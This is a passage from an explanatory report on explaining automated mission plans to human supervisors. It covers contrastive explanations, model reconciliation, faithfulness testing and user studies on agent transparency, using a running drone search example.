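| Not at all | Small detours, normal battery levels and aircraft that are on schedule, apart from their ordinary symbols |

The alert is amber because she has some minutes to decide and the mission will probably succeed if she does nothing. It leads with the finishing time rather than the late arrival at the waypoint, which she can no longer change. An alert at minute 20.5 would already have reported the lateness, and repeating it now would be less informative than the new forecast.

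Two of the plan's rules would not have triggered before the deadline. The plan requires wind below 20 knots, but a headwind of only about 6 knots is enough to slow an aircraft flying at 30 metres a second by this much. The plan also has aircraft 3 take over if aircraft 2 is eight minutes late, but aircraft 2 was due to finish at minute 53, so this rule would not apply until minute 61, after the deadline. The supervisor can see this only if the display shows the delay and the deadline side by side.

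When the display shows nothing about the other aircraft, the supervisor has to be able to tell whether the monitor is still working. A small line at the edge of the screen could show the time of the last check and the version of the plan in use, for example "checked at 22.5, plan 1, approved at 0". If a report then placed the missing boat outside all three search areas, a red alert should take over the top of the screen, and aircraft 2's delay should move to the record of changes.

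## Generating an explanation of a recommendation

At minute 23 the planner switches to the forecast based on past runs, which allows for the headwind. It then recommends moving the last strip of aircraft 2's area to aircraft 3. When aircraft 2 reached its second waypoint, it had 33 minutes of planned searching left, including six for this strip. The supervisor can see the new routes on the map but not the reason for them. If the strip had to move, she would have expected it to go to aircraft 1, which is closer and has time to spare. She can approve the change, reject it or ask about it.

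### Which method answers which question

The software has to do a different calculation for each kind of question.

| Question | How the software can answer it |
|---|---|
| Why this plan? | Find the facts the supervisor is missing that make the plan the best one (model reconciliation) |
| Why not mine? | Plan again with her alternative as a constraint, then compare the two plans (contrastive explanation) |
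| What changed? | Restore earlier data one item at a time and see which item brings back the old plan |
| What would make it fail? | Forecast the mission again with one of the plan's assumptions violated |

Most questions about plans contrast two options, even when the wording mentions only one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a user study on three small planning problems in which the vast majority of questions were contrastive, and sorts these contrastive questions into seven types. "Why is aircraft 3 taking the strip?" could mean "why not aircraft 1?" or "why not leave it with aircraft 2?". These questions have different answers, so the interface should let the supervisor choose which one to ask. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) cautions that contrastive answers may not suit every question about a plan.

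The software can answer "what changed?" by restoring one old input at a time and rerunning the planner. Suppose that at minute 22 the planner still had aircraft 2 searching the strip, and that it has since received a slower pace for aircraft 2, a new battery reading from aircraft 3 and a revised cloud forecast. If the old plan returns only when the old pace is restored, the slower pace explains the change. A list of new data would show all three items but not which one mattered.

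### Planning the supervisor's alternative

Suppose the supervisor asks why the strip can't stay with aircraft 2. A contrastive explanation takes these steps:

1. The software identifies the two plans in the question. Researchers call the planner's choice the "fact" and the supervisor's alternative the "foil".
2. It turns the alternative into a constraint, here "aircraft 2 must search the strip", and adds it to the planning problem.
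3. The planner solves the constrained problem. This gives the best plan it can find that includes her alternative, so the comparison is fair.
4. The software compares the plans on time, cost and risk, and shows the differences.
5. The supervisor accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which adds another constraint.

Based on the four past runs used earlier, aircraft 2 had a 70% chance of finishing by minute 60. Without the strip, it has 27 minutes of planned searching left. Multiplying this by each run's correction factor gives finishing times of minutes 49.5, 52.2, 54.9 and 60.3. The first three meet the deadline and have a combined weight of 0.9, so the chance rises to 90% if aircraft 3 has enough time to spare. The comparison below uses invented battery figures.

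| | Aircraft 3 takes the strip | Aircraft 2 keeps the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing by minute 60 | 90% | 70% |
| Lowest battery level on landing | 22% | 27% |
| Aircraft that change route | 2 | 0 |

The planner's recommendation therefore makes success more likely but uses more battery. The supervisor could reasonably disagree and prefer to save the battery if the aircraft might have to fly again within the hour.

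The same steps work for many other questions. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, covers questions about replacing one action with another, forbidding an action, limiting how often it occurs, or requiring it before or after a certain time. For example, "Why not wait until minute 30?" becomes a constraint that no aircraft may take over the strip before minute 30.

An explanation that compares long plans needs to be short. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) compares plans by cost, duration and number of tasks, and describes only the differences. Its explanations were less repetitive than those of an earlier method, so they took less time to communicate. The evaluation used objective measures on several planning problems, so it doesn't show whether people understood the plans better.

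The supervisor's alternative is sometimes better than the original plan. A planner with only a few seconds to run may return a good plan rather than the best one, and adding her constraint may lead it to a better plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* treats this as a benefit of asking questions, because the exchange can improve the plan as well as her understanding of it. The software should therefore report the comparison even when it favours her alternative.

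### When the alternative is impossible

The supervisor now asks why aircraft 1 can't take the strip. The software adds that assignment as a constraint, but the planner finds no solution because aircraft 1 would land with 17% of its battery and the mission's rules require 20%. Telling the supervisor only "No plan found" would be accurate but unhelpful.

When no plan can meet every goal, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain why by finding goals that conflict. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, but removing any one of them makes the others in the set achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals to give up so that all the remaining goals can be met, with none given up unnecessarily.

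The example has three goals: aircraft 1 searches the strip, finishes its own area and lands with 20% of its battery in reserve. The aircraft can meet any two of these goals but not all three. The three goals together are the minimal unsolvable subset, and each goal by itself is a minimal correction set. The software can therefore report that aircraft 1 can take the strip if it skips part of its own area or lands below the reserve. The supervisor can act on this answer, since she may have the authority to relax the reserve.

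Such answers can become unmanageable because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. One task that Fouilhé and colleagues gave participants had only 19 goals but 224 conflicts and 313 possible corrections. The software has to select a few, ideally ones that involve goals the supervisor might be willing to give up.

A planner may also fail to find a plan that exists. Sarwar studies hybrid systems, in which some quantities, such as fuel, change continuously while others change in steps. In general, no algorithm can determine whether a planning problem of this kind has a solution. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis to try to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists. An interface should distinguish "no plan exists within these limits" from "the planner found no plan in ten seconds", because in the second case running the planner for longer may find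 one.

### A trial with ship's officers

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested contrastive explanations for a supervisor of automated ship navigation. Their planner tries out many courses and speeds and adds up the costs of each one:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Here S is the traffic situation, τ is a possible route and each f is one cost, such as the risk of collision, a breach of the collision rules or deviation from the planned course. The planner chooses the route τ* with the lowest total. The software compares that route with the original one and with the best alternative of a particular kind, such as a turn to port. To keep the text short, it mentions only the cost on which the chosen route has the greatest advantage over the alternative τ′:

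f_exp = argmin [ f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′) ]

It then converts the cost into something a navigator would recognise, such as the closest distance to another ship.

This rule can never select a factor on which the alternative does better. For aircraft 2, it might tell the supervisor that moving the strip raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points but omit the effect on the battery. The statement would be true, but she would approve the plan without knowing its main disadvantage. Including the largest disadvantage would add only one line.

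Four experienced officers watched videos of four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre. They generally found the explanations useful, especially the comparison with an alternative. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the text in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up decisions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request.

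The trial was too small to show that the explanations improve decisions. It also did not compare officers who had the explanations with officers who did not, and participants could pause and rewind the video. The researchers warn that people may have liked the explanations because they were new.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter, where two ships were approaching head-on. The officers wanted to contact the other ships and make a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The planner could not propose this because it could not communicate with other ships. A contrastive explanation covers only options that the planner can represent. In the search, the supervisor might want to borrow a helicopter from the coastguard, so she must be able to reject the recommendation without picking another plan from the planner's list.

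### Correcting the supervisor's picture

People also find a plan puzzling when they and the planner are working from different facts. If M is the supervisor's understanding of the situation and π is the recommended plan, model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that π is the best plan in M + E.

Suppose the supervisor doesn't know five facts in the planner's model: a headwind is slowing aircraft 2, aircraft 1 has a weak battery, aircraft 3 has a poor radio link, aircraft 4 can relay aircraft 3's signals, and cloud is forming to the north. She expects aircraft 2 to finish at minute 55.5 and thinks it needs no help. The software adds different combinations of these facts to its model of her understanding and checks which plan then looks best.

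| Correction to the supervisor's picture | Best plan in the corrected picture |
|---|---|
| None | Aircraft 2 keeps the strip |
| Headwind | Aircraft 1 takes the strip |
| Aircraft 1's battery | Aircraft 2 keeps the strip |
| Headwind and aircraft 1's battery | Aircraft 3 takes the strip |

No single correction is enough, but correcting both the headwind and the battery makes the planner's recommendation the best plan. The software can show the supervisor those two differences and leave out the other three. The search can be slow, because the software has to plan again for each combination it tests. With five differences there are at most 15 combinations of one or two corrections, but with 20 differences there are 210.

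Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, describe a planning aid for fire chiefs that uses this method. They distinguish four kinds of explanation:

- A model patch lists every difference between the two models, including irrelevant ones.
- A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. The software can find these quickly, but the list may still be long.
- A minimally complete explanation gives the smallest set of corrections that justifies the plan. It is short but slow to compute.
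- A minimally monotonic explanation also avoids becoming incomplete when the person later learns about other differences.

The last kind would matter if the supervisor accepted the plan and then learned that aircraft 3 has a poor radio link. She might withdraw her approval unless the explanation had also mentioned the relay through aircraft 4.

The error may be in the planner's model, so RADAR lets the user reject individual corrections. In one example, the planner's model requires the user to alert a station's fire chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The user accepts this rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and RADAR plans again with the corrected model. Likewise, if the supervisor knows that the battery gauge on aircraft 1 reads too low, she should be able to reject the correction about its battery and get a new recommendation.

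Finding out what the supervisor believes is harder. If the software wrongly assumes that she noticed the headwind on the display, it will mention only the battery, and the recommendation will still look unnecessary to her.

Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so Grover and colleagues ran their user study with 56 students using iPass, a related system that helps students plan their degrees. One version of iPass pointed out broken rules, one suggested courses, one did both and one did neither. Students with both aids finished significantly faster than those with neither, but neither aid alone made a significant difference.

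The two versions that suggested courses also offered explanations, but students opened them an average of only 0.14 times in one version and 0.91 times in the other. The explanations therefore probably contributed little to the faster times. The system also used plan patches and assumed that students knew none of the rules, so the study did not test whether the smallest correction helps someone whose understanding is mostly right. Students tended to prefer the aid that pointed out broken rules, because it identified specific errors when they were stuck.

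### Explaining failure and the chance of success

The best available plan may still be likely to fail. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich) therefore distinguishes explaining why an algorithm chose a plan from explaining whether the plan suits the situation. The second kind of explanation uses the assumption checks described earlier. The software lists the assumptions that do not hold, gives the plan's chance of success and calculates what that chance would be if a particular assumption changed.

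In one example, a simulated robot arranges blocks on a table. Early in one run, its chance of success was about 5%. Five assumptions were violated, but the software calculated that correcting only the one about gripping blocks would raise the chance to about 75%. This calculation is much more useful than a list of violated assumptions because it shows which problem to fix. If the robot then fails, the assumptions violated just beforehand can help explain the failure.

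The software can use the same calculation to show what would make the plan fail. For the new search plan, it starts from the 90% chance of success and recalculates it with each assumption violated in turn. If a stronger headwind would reduce the chance to 50% and a lost radio link would reduce it only to 88%, the supervisor should monitor the wind.

These figures come from patterns in past runs, which may not show what causes success. If earlier aircraft often had both headwinds and cold batteries, the software might predict a large benefit from warming the batteries even though the wind caused the failures. Cao and colleagues tested the explanations only in simulation and judged their quality themselves. They also note that names such as "hasPossession" would mean little to other people.

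A robot can also use past failures to explain a new one. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that keeps separate success rates for different conditions, such as when its gripper is jammed. If the gripper fails to close, the robot compares recent events with those records, infers that a jam is the most likely cause and uses the matching success rates for later steps. It can then tell its human partner that an instruction will fail and propose another way to do the task. In an online study, people preferred this robot to ones without these abilities, but that doesn't show that they corrected faults more quickly.

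An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no written list of assumptions to check. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains such an agent's errors with a picture of the world in which it would have acted as the user wanted. The agent has a world model that predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. The researchers trained a second model on the same records in reverse order, to generate the earlier scene from the later scene and the action. The user names the action she wanted, the first model predicts its result, and the second generates the scene that should have come before that result.

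Seventy people watched agents fail at making coffee in a simple video game. They identified what had changed in the scene by choosing an object and a verb phrase from lists, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. All of them saw a video and four snapshots of the run, and 37 also saw generated pictures of the scenes the agent needed.

| Change that made the agent fail | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
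|---|---|---|
| Someone moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Someone removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Someone removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Participants with the pictures also reported greater trust and lower workload, and took about the same time. These are the clearest gains in any of the user studies described here, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers trained each agent in an unchanging scene so that it would fail when they altered something. The cause of failure was therefore always a visible difference between the expected scene and the real one, and the generated picture showed the expected scene. A headwind would be much harder to show in a picture. The study did not test whether people could use what they learned to make the agent succeed.

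### Explaining before and after the mission

Participants in the coffee study took about three and a half minutes per failure, including watching the video and writing down their reasons. A supervisor with 37 minutes left in a search can seldom spend that long on one explanation.

Before the mission, the supervisor has more time to ask the planner to justify the division of the search areas, test her own alternatives and learn which assumptions matter most. There is also time for slow calculations, such as finding the smallest correction to her understanding of the mission. If she learns before take-off that aircraft 1 has a weak battery, the recommendation at minute 23 will need less explaining.

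Software can also explain a decision shortly before the planner carries it out. Jose and colleagues simulate the ship and the surrounding traffic in five-second steps, running the planner after each step until it first departs from the original course, so the officer sees the explanation before the manoeuvre begins. The forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, so an early explanation may describe a manoeuvre that the planner later drops. The four officers disagreed about when the explanations should appear.

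Military training has long set aside time for explanation after a mission. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an early example in Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army infantry captains. The trainee gives each platoon a task, such as clearing a building, and the software splits it into smaller tasks for squads and teams. This can make it hard for the trainee to see how an order led to a particular soldier's actions.

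The game records thousands of events during a mission. In the review afterwards, the trainee can replay the mission and jump to marked events such as first contact with the enemy. The trainee can also click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about his platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and ammunition. The software answers each question by putting details from the record into prepared sentences.

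None of the five questions is a "why" question. The software's procedures had a platoon secure the area around a building before attacking it, but did not include the reason for that order. Van Lent and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed procedures with a planner that works from basic principles, so that the software could retrace its reasoning. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of soldiers thought it had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations. The system therefore shows that explaining a mission afterwards was technically possible at the time, but not that the explanations helped captains learn.

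### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that chose the plan. A true statement can still be unfaithful. For example, the software might display that it chose aircraft 3 for its good camera. The camera may be good, but if the planner didn't use camera quality to choose, the supervisor has learned nothing about why it chose aircraft 3. She might then have someone adjust the camera on aircraft 1 to try to change the recommendation, which wouldn't work.

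A tester can check whether a stated reason affected the decision by changing that condition in the model and running the planner again. For example, if the software lists aircraft 1's battery as the reason it is unsuitable, the tester sets the battery to full. If the planner now chooses aircraft 1, the battery affected the decision. Van Lent and colleagues describe an older system called Debrief that worked in a similar way. It retrieved the situation in which a simulated pilot had made a decision, altered parts of it and reported which ones were critical.

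When two reasons are each sufficient, changing one fact at a time can make a real reason appear not to matter. If a weak battery and a broken camera would each rule out aircraft 1, fixing only one leaves the recommendation unchanged. The tester therefore also has to change facts in combination. Changing facts that the explanation did not mention is also useful. If a small change in cloud cover would reverse the recommendation, the explanation has left out something important.

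Explanations derived from the planner are easier to trust in this respect because they use its own data, but they can still mislead.

| Explanation | Where its content comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | The planner's costs for both plans | It may omit the alternative's advantages |
| Model reconciliation | The planner's model and an estimate of the supervisor's picture | The estimate may be wrong |
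| Assumption checks | Past runs | It may mistake a pattern for a cause |
| World-model picture | A second model that learned from the agent's records | The agent might not act as wanted even in the scene shown |
| Language model's rewording | A planner's result that the model puts into ordinary language | The wording may change the meaning |
| Language model's own account | Text that the model writes about a plan | The stated reasons may have had no effect on the choice |

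Mistakes can also arise when the calculation is turned into text. In the block-arranging example, Cao and colleagues write that the chance of success later rose to about 75% because the assumption about gripping had become true, but the explanation printed for that moment still lists the same assumption as violated. At least one of the two must be wrong, and a user could not tell which.

Faithful explanations can expose faults in the planner. Early versions of Full Spectrum Command also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these questions partly to keep trainees focused on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Removing the questions hid the fault without correcting it. Testers of a mission planner should look for such answers before anyone uses the system.

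### Answers worded by a language model

A language model lets the supervisor ask questions in her own words. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a conventional planner still calculates which goals conflict. Separate copies of a language model suggest questions, translate the user's question into a form the planning software can process, and put the answer into ordinary language.

The researchers tested the system with 131 people, who had to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 activities was worth a set number of points, and the afternoon was too short to fit them all. One group of 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. The other 66 could type questions to the language model or pick its suggestions.

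| Result | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants with the maximum score | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful. People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. The questions may have helped, or more motivated participants may have asked more of them. Participants' approval was again stronger than their results, as it was at NASA's ground station. The participants were members of the public working on a single task, so the result may not apply to trained supervisors.

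Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. At that rate, the average participant would have had about one question mistranslated. Most errors were fairly harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. The model had written about 62% of the questions that participants used. If the sample included those, the accuracy for questions in participants' own words may have been lower.

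The researchers did not measure whether the language model summarised the planner's answers correctly, and errors there could do more harm. For example, the planner may find that aircraft 1 can take the strip if it skips part of its own area or lands with less than the reserve. If the language model writes "and" instead of "or", the sentence still reads well, but the supervisor may reject a workable plan. People's readiness to accept a persuasive but wrong explanation is part of the wider problem of over-reliance.

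Templates led to much the same scores, and their wording is easier to check in advance. A cautious design would therefore use the language model to interpret questions, and use templates to state the reasons, figures and aircraft names. If the language model also writes the answer, the display can show the planner's original result beneath it, and a simple program can check that the names and numbers match.

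These safeguards don't work if a language model also makes the plan, because there may be no separate calculation to check its explanation against. A tester can still change the condition given as the reason and run the model again, but the model may produce different plans even when nothing has changed, so one run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the model's explanation for choosing aircraft 3 is that aircraft 1 has a weak battery. The tester could run the model 20 times with the weak battery and 20 times with a full one. If it chose aircraft 3 in 18 runs with the weak battery and 17 with the full one, there would be little sign that the battery had affected the choice.

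## Experiments on transparency in mission planning

A supervisor with a minute to approve a new plan may have no time to question the planner. A transparent display gives her the reasons for the plan before she asks. Researchers have tested whether such displays help people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Most of the experiments use simulated uncrewed vehicles, and many follow the same model of what a display should contain.

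### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues' situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model has three levels, which match the three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. For the recommendation at minute 23, the screen could show one line for each level.

| Level | What it covers | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner's current state, goals and proposed actions | "Aircraft 3 takes the last strip of aircraft 2's area." |
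| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it took into account | "Headwind is slowing aircraft 2. Aircraft 1 would land below its 20% battery reserve." |
| 3 | Forecasts, the chance of success and uncertainty | "Chance of finishing by minute 60: 90%, or 70% with no change. Assumes the headwind stays the same." |

The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and a display can leave one out, whereas each level in Endsley's account of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3). The main experiments added the levels in order, so they can't show whether that shorter display would work as well.

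The model's developers expected level 2 to help because people often have information that the planner lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that displays the three constraints behind its plan. Someone who has read an intelligence report may know that one constraint no longer matters, and can tell the planner to ignore it. If the display had shown only the plan, they might never have realised that a better plan was available.

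The 2018 paper also extends the model to run in both directions, so that the software has information about the person's goals, reasoning and responsibilities. In the search, this would include the fact that the supervisor is busy with aircraft 4's camera. The experiments below tested only the original direction, from planner to person.

### Choosing between plan A and plan B

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had college students direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In three of the eight missions in each block, plan B was better because of something the software's calculation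 did not include, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

A participant who always accepted plan A would therefore be right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. In general:

overall accuracy = (5 × share of good recommendations accepted + 3 × share of bad recommendations rejected) / 8

Three invented participants show why the overall figure is not enough.

| Participant | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Overall accuracy |
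|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Checks, but often gets it wrong | 80% | 33% | 62.5% |
| Checks well | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first two have the same score, although the first adds nothing to the planner and the second catches one bad plan in three. An experiment on supervision therefore has to report acceptances and rejections separately. A display that only persuaded people to accept more good plans would raise the overall score without helping them catch bad ones.

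Mercado and colleagues found that participants were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all three levels of transparency. Neither workload nor response time increased, although earlier research had found that transparency raised both. In 2014, for instance, Helldin and colleagues showed people how accurate the sensors were in a target classification task. Performance improved, but decisions took longer and workload rose, according to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues.

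Participants also trusted the software more as transparency increased, even though it was wrong in three missions out of eight. They rejected more of its mistakes as well, so the rise in trust is not alarming. Trust may have risen because people come to trust software that shows when its output is uncertain.

In this experiment the third level combined forecasts with uncertainty, so either could have produced the gain. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues separated the two in a similar base defence task, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). One display had levels 1 and 2, another added forecasts, and a third added forecasts and uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload again did not rise, but response times increased significantly with transparency.

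The layout may have contributed to the delay. Mercado and colleagues presented the information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, with text and a sliding scale, which gave participants another place to look. The two experiments compared different sets of displays, however, so the layout is only a possible explanation. A few more seconds would matter if the planner revised its plan every ten seconds, but hardly at minute 23 of the search.

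Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) report figures for the step from transparency level 1 to level 2 in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. In their experiment, 22 undergraduates assigned uncrewed vehicles with the help of a recommendation and monitored a system that keeps a ship on its path.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75% | 82% |
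| Workload (lower is better) | 42 | 36 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 17 | 23 |
| Self-rated loss of touch with the task | 14 | 12 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But in the vehicle task, the level 2 display showed scores that participants with the level 1 display had to calculate from a formula, so some of the gain may have come from sparing people arithmetic. The accuracy figure also covers both tasks, so it doesn't show how many bad recommendations participants caught.

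### The size of the benefit

Australian researchers have used a longer version of the plan A and plan B task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the software was right in 75% of missions, so a participant who always accepted its advice would score 75%. Every participant used both a low-transparency display, roughly level 1, and a high-transparency display with all three levels. Some also saw how confident the software was in its advice. Participants used the advice more accurately with the high-transparency display, but the confidence information did not improve their accuracy.

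A planner's self-assessment such as "90% sure" may therefore show the supervisor that a recommendation is probably right without helping her find the ones that are wrong. If the planner names the headwind and aircraft 1's battery instead, she has something to check. The result concerns a choice between two plans, though, and a forecast may still help her decide whether to watch a mission more closely.

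The average benefit of transparency in this task is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* based its sample size on an effect size of d = 0.43 from the same team's earlier experiments, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, a display with that effect would raise average accuracy by about four points, or about four more correct decisions per 100 recommendations.

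The new study, whose first experiment had 73 students and 150 missions, looks at letting people choose their own level of transparency. In the search, the supervisor could then keep the forecast on screen and open the reasons only when the recommendation surprised her. That would save reading time, but she might not open the reasons for a bad plan that looked ordinary.

### Reasons without a recommendation

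In nearly all of this work, people received the reasons and the recommendation together. Some researchers worry that a recommendation discourages people from studying the reasons, and think it would be better to supply the information and let people decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students.

Each student completed 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. In each mission, the student had 60 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles based on their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The importance of each criterion changed from mission to mission. Symbols on the map marked traffic and other factors that would affect a vehicle if they lay on its path.

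One group saw only the map and the basic figures, a second also saw the software's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw how the software had reached those scores. The software sometimes overlooked a factor or miscalculated its effect. An overlooked factor appeared on the third group's display as a missing symbol, which a student could spot by checking the map, while the only sign of it on the second group's display was a wrong total.

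Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. But students who had a recommendation were worse at judging whether the software's information was correct. This supports the worry that people look less carefully when they are given an answer.

The extra information made decisions faster and reduced workload with or without a recommendation. It significantly improved the accuracy of choices only when there was a recommendation. The researchers had thought the opposite more likely. Removing the recommendation made students examine the information more closely, but this did not improve their choices.

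For the search, these results are evidence against hiding the planner's recommendation from the supervisor to make her think. But they also suggest that a supervisor who approves the move to aircraft 3 may not notice that the display has the wrong wind speed, and may use the same figure ten minutes later for a decision of her own.

Gegoff and colleagues also point out that transparency has not always helped people reject bad advice. In some earlier experiments, it made people more inclined to agree with the software, and the share of bad recommendations they rejected stayed the same or fell. Designers therefore can't assume that transparency will bring the improvement Mercado and colleagues found in both columns.

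### Watching a robot without choosing a plan

Supervisors spend much of their time watching, with no plan to approve. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested transparency in a monitoring task. Forty-five students watched an icon of a ground vehicle follow a fixed path past hazardous and favourable areas, and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw the areas that explained its behaviour, and a third saw those areas along with forecasts and uncertainty.

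The researchers expected awareness to rise with each addition, but neither awareness nor workload differed significantly between the groups. Scores on one trust survey rose during the experiment only in the second group. The experiment divided 45 people among three displays, so it could have missed a modest benefit and is weak evidence that transparency has no effect.

Selkowitz and colleagues later got a different result with the same kind of robot, a simulated mule that carries supplies for a squad. In their experiment, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, each participant used all four versions of a display while watching the surroundings for threats. The designers had tested the display's icons with users. Adding forecasts to the robot's status and reasons helped participants understand why it acted as it did and predict what it would do next, without changing their workload.

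This design was better able to detect a difference because it compared the same person's scores under different displays. The effect was still small, with the type of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in awareness scores. The participants did not have to approve or reject the robot's plans, so the gain in awareness doesn't show that they would have made better decisions.

The fourth version of the display added information about uncertainty, which brought no further benefit. But in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, performance was highest when uncertainty was included. The difference may be due to the tasks, since knowing that a forecast is uncertain can help someone choose between two plans but may not help them answer questions about a robot's next move.

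### When an extra detail encouraged complacency

More information can also undo a benefit. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people guided a convoy of three vehicles. RoboLeader, a program that manages a team of robots for the operator, recommended route changes. Participants also had a map with icons for possible events and messages from a commander about activity in the area. The researchers varied the text that came with each recommendation.

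| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | A notice that RoboLeader recommends a new route |
| Reason | "Dense Fog ahead" |
| Reason and age of the information | "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour" |

In the first experiment, the map showed events only on the current route. Participants who received the reason for a recommendation were less complacent, meaning they accepted fewer wrong recommendations, and chose better routes than those who received no reason. They did not take longer or report more workload. Participants who were also told how old the information was did about as badly as those who received no reason.

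The two groups that performed worse reported more trust in RoboLeader, so a designer who relied on a trust survey would have chosen one of their displays.

The problem with the third version was probably ambiguity, because readers could not tell from the text whether fog reported an hour earlier had cleared. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one unclear detail and does not establish a limit on how much reasoning people can absorb. For aircraft 2, "wind reading 12 minutes old" could cause the same difficulty. Adding what the age means for the decision would make the line clearer, for example "wind reading 12 minutes old: finish could be up to 3 minutes later".

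In the second experiment, the map showed events on both the current and the alternative route. Giving the reason made little difference this time, presumably because participants could compare the routes themselves. Participants made quicker and poorer decisions when shown the age of the information, which again appeared to encourage complacency. They also differed more from one another. Those who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the rest when the message included reasoning.

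*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation behind both experiments, compares them directly. When people could see events on both routes, they rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, regardless of the text's content, and reported less trust in RoboLeader. Some of the rejected recommendations may have been good, so more rejections don't necessarily mean better decisions. But the comparison suggests that facts about the world can change people's decisions as much as facts about the software's reasoning can.

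### How automation affects awareness

A supervisor can see everything about a plan on a display and still be less aware than if she had made the plan herself. Roth and Schulte (2022) studied this in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* with ten military helicopter pilots, who averaged about 2,500 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot had three drones to scout for a transport mission. During the mission, ground units asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the plan.

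The pilots worked in three ways. They fitted in the request themselves, chose from a range of workable solutions that the software had found, or received the solution that the software rated best, which they could accept or change. At an unannounced moment, the simulation froze. The pilots then marked each drone's position on an empty map and drew the area where they thought it could be.

| Measure | Pilot plans alone | Pilot chooses from solutions | Software proposes one solution |
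|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 25.2 seconds | 17.9 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in drone positions, compared with planning alone | 100% | 97% | 125% |
| Area of uncertainty, compared with planning alone | 100% | 79% | 130% |

The pilots were fastest and reported the least workload when they were given a single proposal, but they also knew the least about where their drones were. Roth and Schulte think that people remember both a solution and the reasons for it when they work through the decision themselves. The earlier navigation experiment suggested the same cause, since people lost awareness when an expert system did the work for them.

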